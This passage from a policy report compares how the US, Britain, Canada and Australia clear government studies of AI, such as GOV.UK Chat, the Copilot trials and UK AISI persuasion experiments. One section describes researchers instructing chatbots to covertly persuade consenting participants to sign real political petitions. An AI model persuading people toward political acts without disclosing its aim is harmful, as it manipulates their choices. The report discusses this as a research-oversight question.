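The chatbot became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had used it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

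Yet the project was not especially fast. The public pilot started ten months after the first results were published, and the team worked on accuracy and safety in between. The post with results from both pilots came out on 16 March 2026, 16 months after the first pilot began. By then, accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The developers seem to have spent most of the time improving the chatbot, which would have taken just as long under a law like the Paperwork Reduction Act.

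### The Copilot trials

Britain and Australia have also run large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gave it to about 7,600 federal staff from January to June 2024 and published an evaluation that October. In surveys, 69% of respondents said Copilot helped them finish tasks faster. The British trial covered 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

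These trials are poor evidence about the effects of US clearance, because a US department could usually survey its own staff about an AI assistant without clearance. Britain's survey controls also exclude central government staff.

The British estimate also relied on people's own impressions, which can be badly wrong, as Colorado's trial with benefit adjudicators suggests. Britain's Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated the use of about 1,000 Copilot licences in the same period. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made them more productive.

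### Canada and Australia

Canada's main rules apply to "public opinion research", meaning the planned, systematic collection of opinions by or for the federal government. The department that wants the research decides whether to go ahead. If it hires an outside firm, it must work with Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, which advises on the research and arranges the contract. There is no public comment period before the study.

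The rules are about opinions, so they generally don't cover research that only records facts or behaviour. A Canadian department could therefore give people tasks, watch them use a chatbot and count their mistakes without treating this as public opinion research. The rules would apply if it asked people how satisfied they were. The US does almost the opposite, since OIRA's 2024 memorandum exempts questions about testers' impressions but not the measurement of outcomes.

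Canada is stricter about publishing results. A department that pays for opinion research must send a written report to the national library within six months of the end of data collection, and the library makes the report public. The chatbot trial's results would become public on this schedule even if they embarrassed the department.

Australia has had a body closer to OIRA, the Statistical Clearing House in the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which reviewed federal agencies' plans to survey businesses. By 2005 it had operated for eight years and reviewed 724 surveys, according to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2005). It eventually approved them all, but many agencies changed their methods during the review, which often made the surveys much less burdensome for businesses. It is unclear whether the clearing house still operates. It would not have reviewed a trial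 of a benefits chatbot, because the participants would be answering as individuals.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics also puts proposals for its own new surveys before Parliament. Its *Proposal for statistical collection* describes a business survey with a set of questions that changes each cycle, starting with questions about firms' managers in 2024–25. This design could make it easier to add questions about AI later, as with the US Census Bureau's business survey.

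### The chatbot trial in three countries

The table below assumes that a department in each country starts work on 1 February 2027 and takes 70 days to draft the study, as in the nine-month US calendar. The British range includes up to four weeks for ethics and data protection checks after drafting. The Canadian date includes six weeks to arrange a contract with a survey firm. These periods are illustrative because neither country appears to publish typical times.

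| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency, then OMB | The department | The department |
| Public comment before the trial | 60 days, then at least 30 | None | None |
| What else could delay it | Privacy and ethics review | Privacy and ethics review | Privacy and ethics review, and the contract |
| When it could start | Late October | Mid-April to mid-May | Late May |

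On these assumptions, the US trial would start five to six and a half months after the other two. But a US agency with a suitable generic clearance already in place could start in late April, at about the same time as the British department.

The British and Canadian departments could also change the trial more easily. If the chatbot gained a new feature in March, either department could add a question about it and ask its own reviewers to reassess the trial, without another round of public comment.

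### Why UK AISI is faster

The lack of a central approval step explains part of the difference. The legal steps for US clearance would have delayed the start of UK AISI's large persuasion experiment by about 130 days, from early December 2024 to mid-April 2025. Adding the full nine months of the US calendar would overstate the delay, because the institute must also have spent time designing the study. It has not published how long that took.

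The researchers used conversations from the first part of the experiment to train more persuasive models for the second, and used the third to answer remaining questions. A US agency could run an experiment this way under a sufficiently broad generic clearance, but would have to anticipate the later parts when it applied.

The online panel company Prolific made it possible to question almost 10,000 people in 13 days. NIST could pay the same company to recruit Americans, but it would still need clearance before starting. Panels also don't suit every study. People who regularly complete online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than many applicants for food assistance, and few of them may be applying for it. A benefits agency would often do better to recruit from its own records, although that takes longer.

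Money and staff may be just as important as the lack of an approval requirement. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can write a study, build software to run thousands of conversations at once and pay RAND for work it does not want to do itself. The US Treasury has only a handful of evaluators and could not have run the persuasion experiments even if Congress had exempted them from the Act.

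A better test would compare ordinary British departments with ordinary American ones. If British departments with no special AI team also ran many rigorous trials, this would suggest that looser rules encourage evaluation. GOV.UK Chat provides only limited evidence of this, because the Government Digital Service employs specialists in data science and user research. US states need no clearance, and their record suggests that most departments would need more than permission to run rigorous trials.

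### What looser control costs

UK AISI's petition experiments show a possible drawback of running studies without public notice. The researchers told chatbots to persuade people to sign petitions without revealing this aim. The petitions concerned current political issues, such as facial recognition and limits on benefits for families with more than two children. People who signed gave their real names and email addresses to campaign groups. Participants had consented to take part, could stop at any point and learned the experiment's purpose afterwards.

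The paper mentions only one approval, from the institute's own Research Assurance Board. In the US, the public would have learned in advance, from a notice, that a government body planned to use AI to influence people's political behaviour. Most such notices attract no comments, but this one might well have attracted some. Critics could have objected to the government adding signatures to political petitions, or suggested using invented petitions instead. The researchers could have replied that only real petitions would show what people actually do. The institute registered its plans before the experiments, which makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the results but gives the public no say in whether the study should happen.

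British departments can also publish weaker survey results than OIRA would be likely to accept. The Government Digital Service reported that 73% of people in a follow-up survey of app users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. The app pilot had 641 users, but the service analysed only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 of them. Even if those 45 people were typical, the margin of error would be about 13 or 14 percentage points. The earlier test had found nearly 70% and just under 65% respectively, so the surveys cannot show that people had come to like the chatbot more. The accuracy scores are much stronger evidence, because they are based on 1,338 questions in the app pilot.

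The UK also lacks a full count of how much of the public's time its government uses. HMRC's latest report on the cost of its surveys covers only two, both about trade, because the controls now apply only to official statistics. Some departments used to count more. The Department of Energy and Climate Change reported that its surveys took 6,600 hours of households' and individuals' time in 2013–14. UK AISI's large persuasion study took about twice as long in total, though its participants chose to take part and were paid.

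Britain limits how often small firms are surveyed. Under a long-standing rule, a business with fewer than ten employees should not be in more than one official survey at a time. After completing one, it is exempt from most others for at least three years. OIRA sets no similar limit for small American firms.

There is less evidence that looser control leads to duplicate studies of AI. The two British Copilot evaluations overlapped in time and subject, and a central reviewer might have asked the departments to combine them. Fewer civil servants would then have had to fill in questionnaires, but the government might have had only the estimate that Copilot saved 26 minutes a day, without a second study that cast doubt on whether the time saved made anyone more productive.
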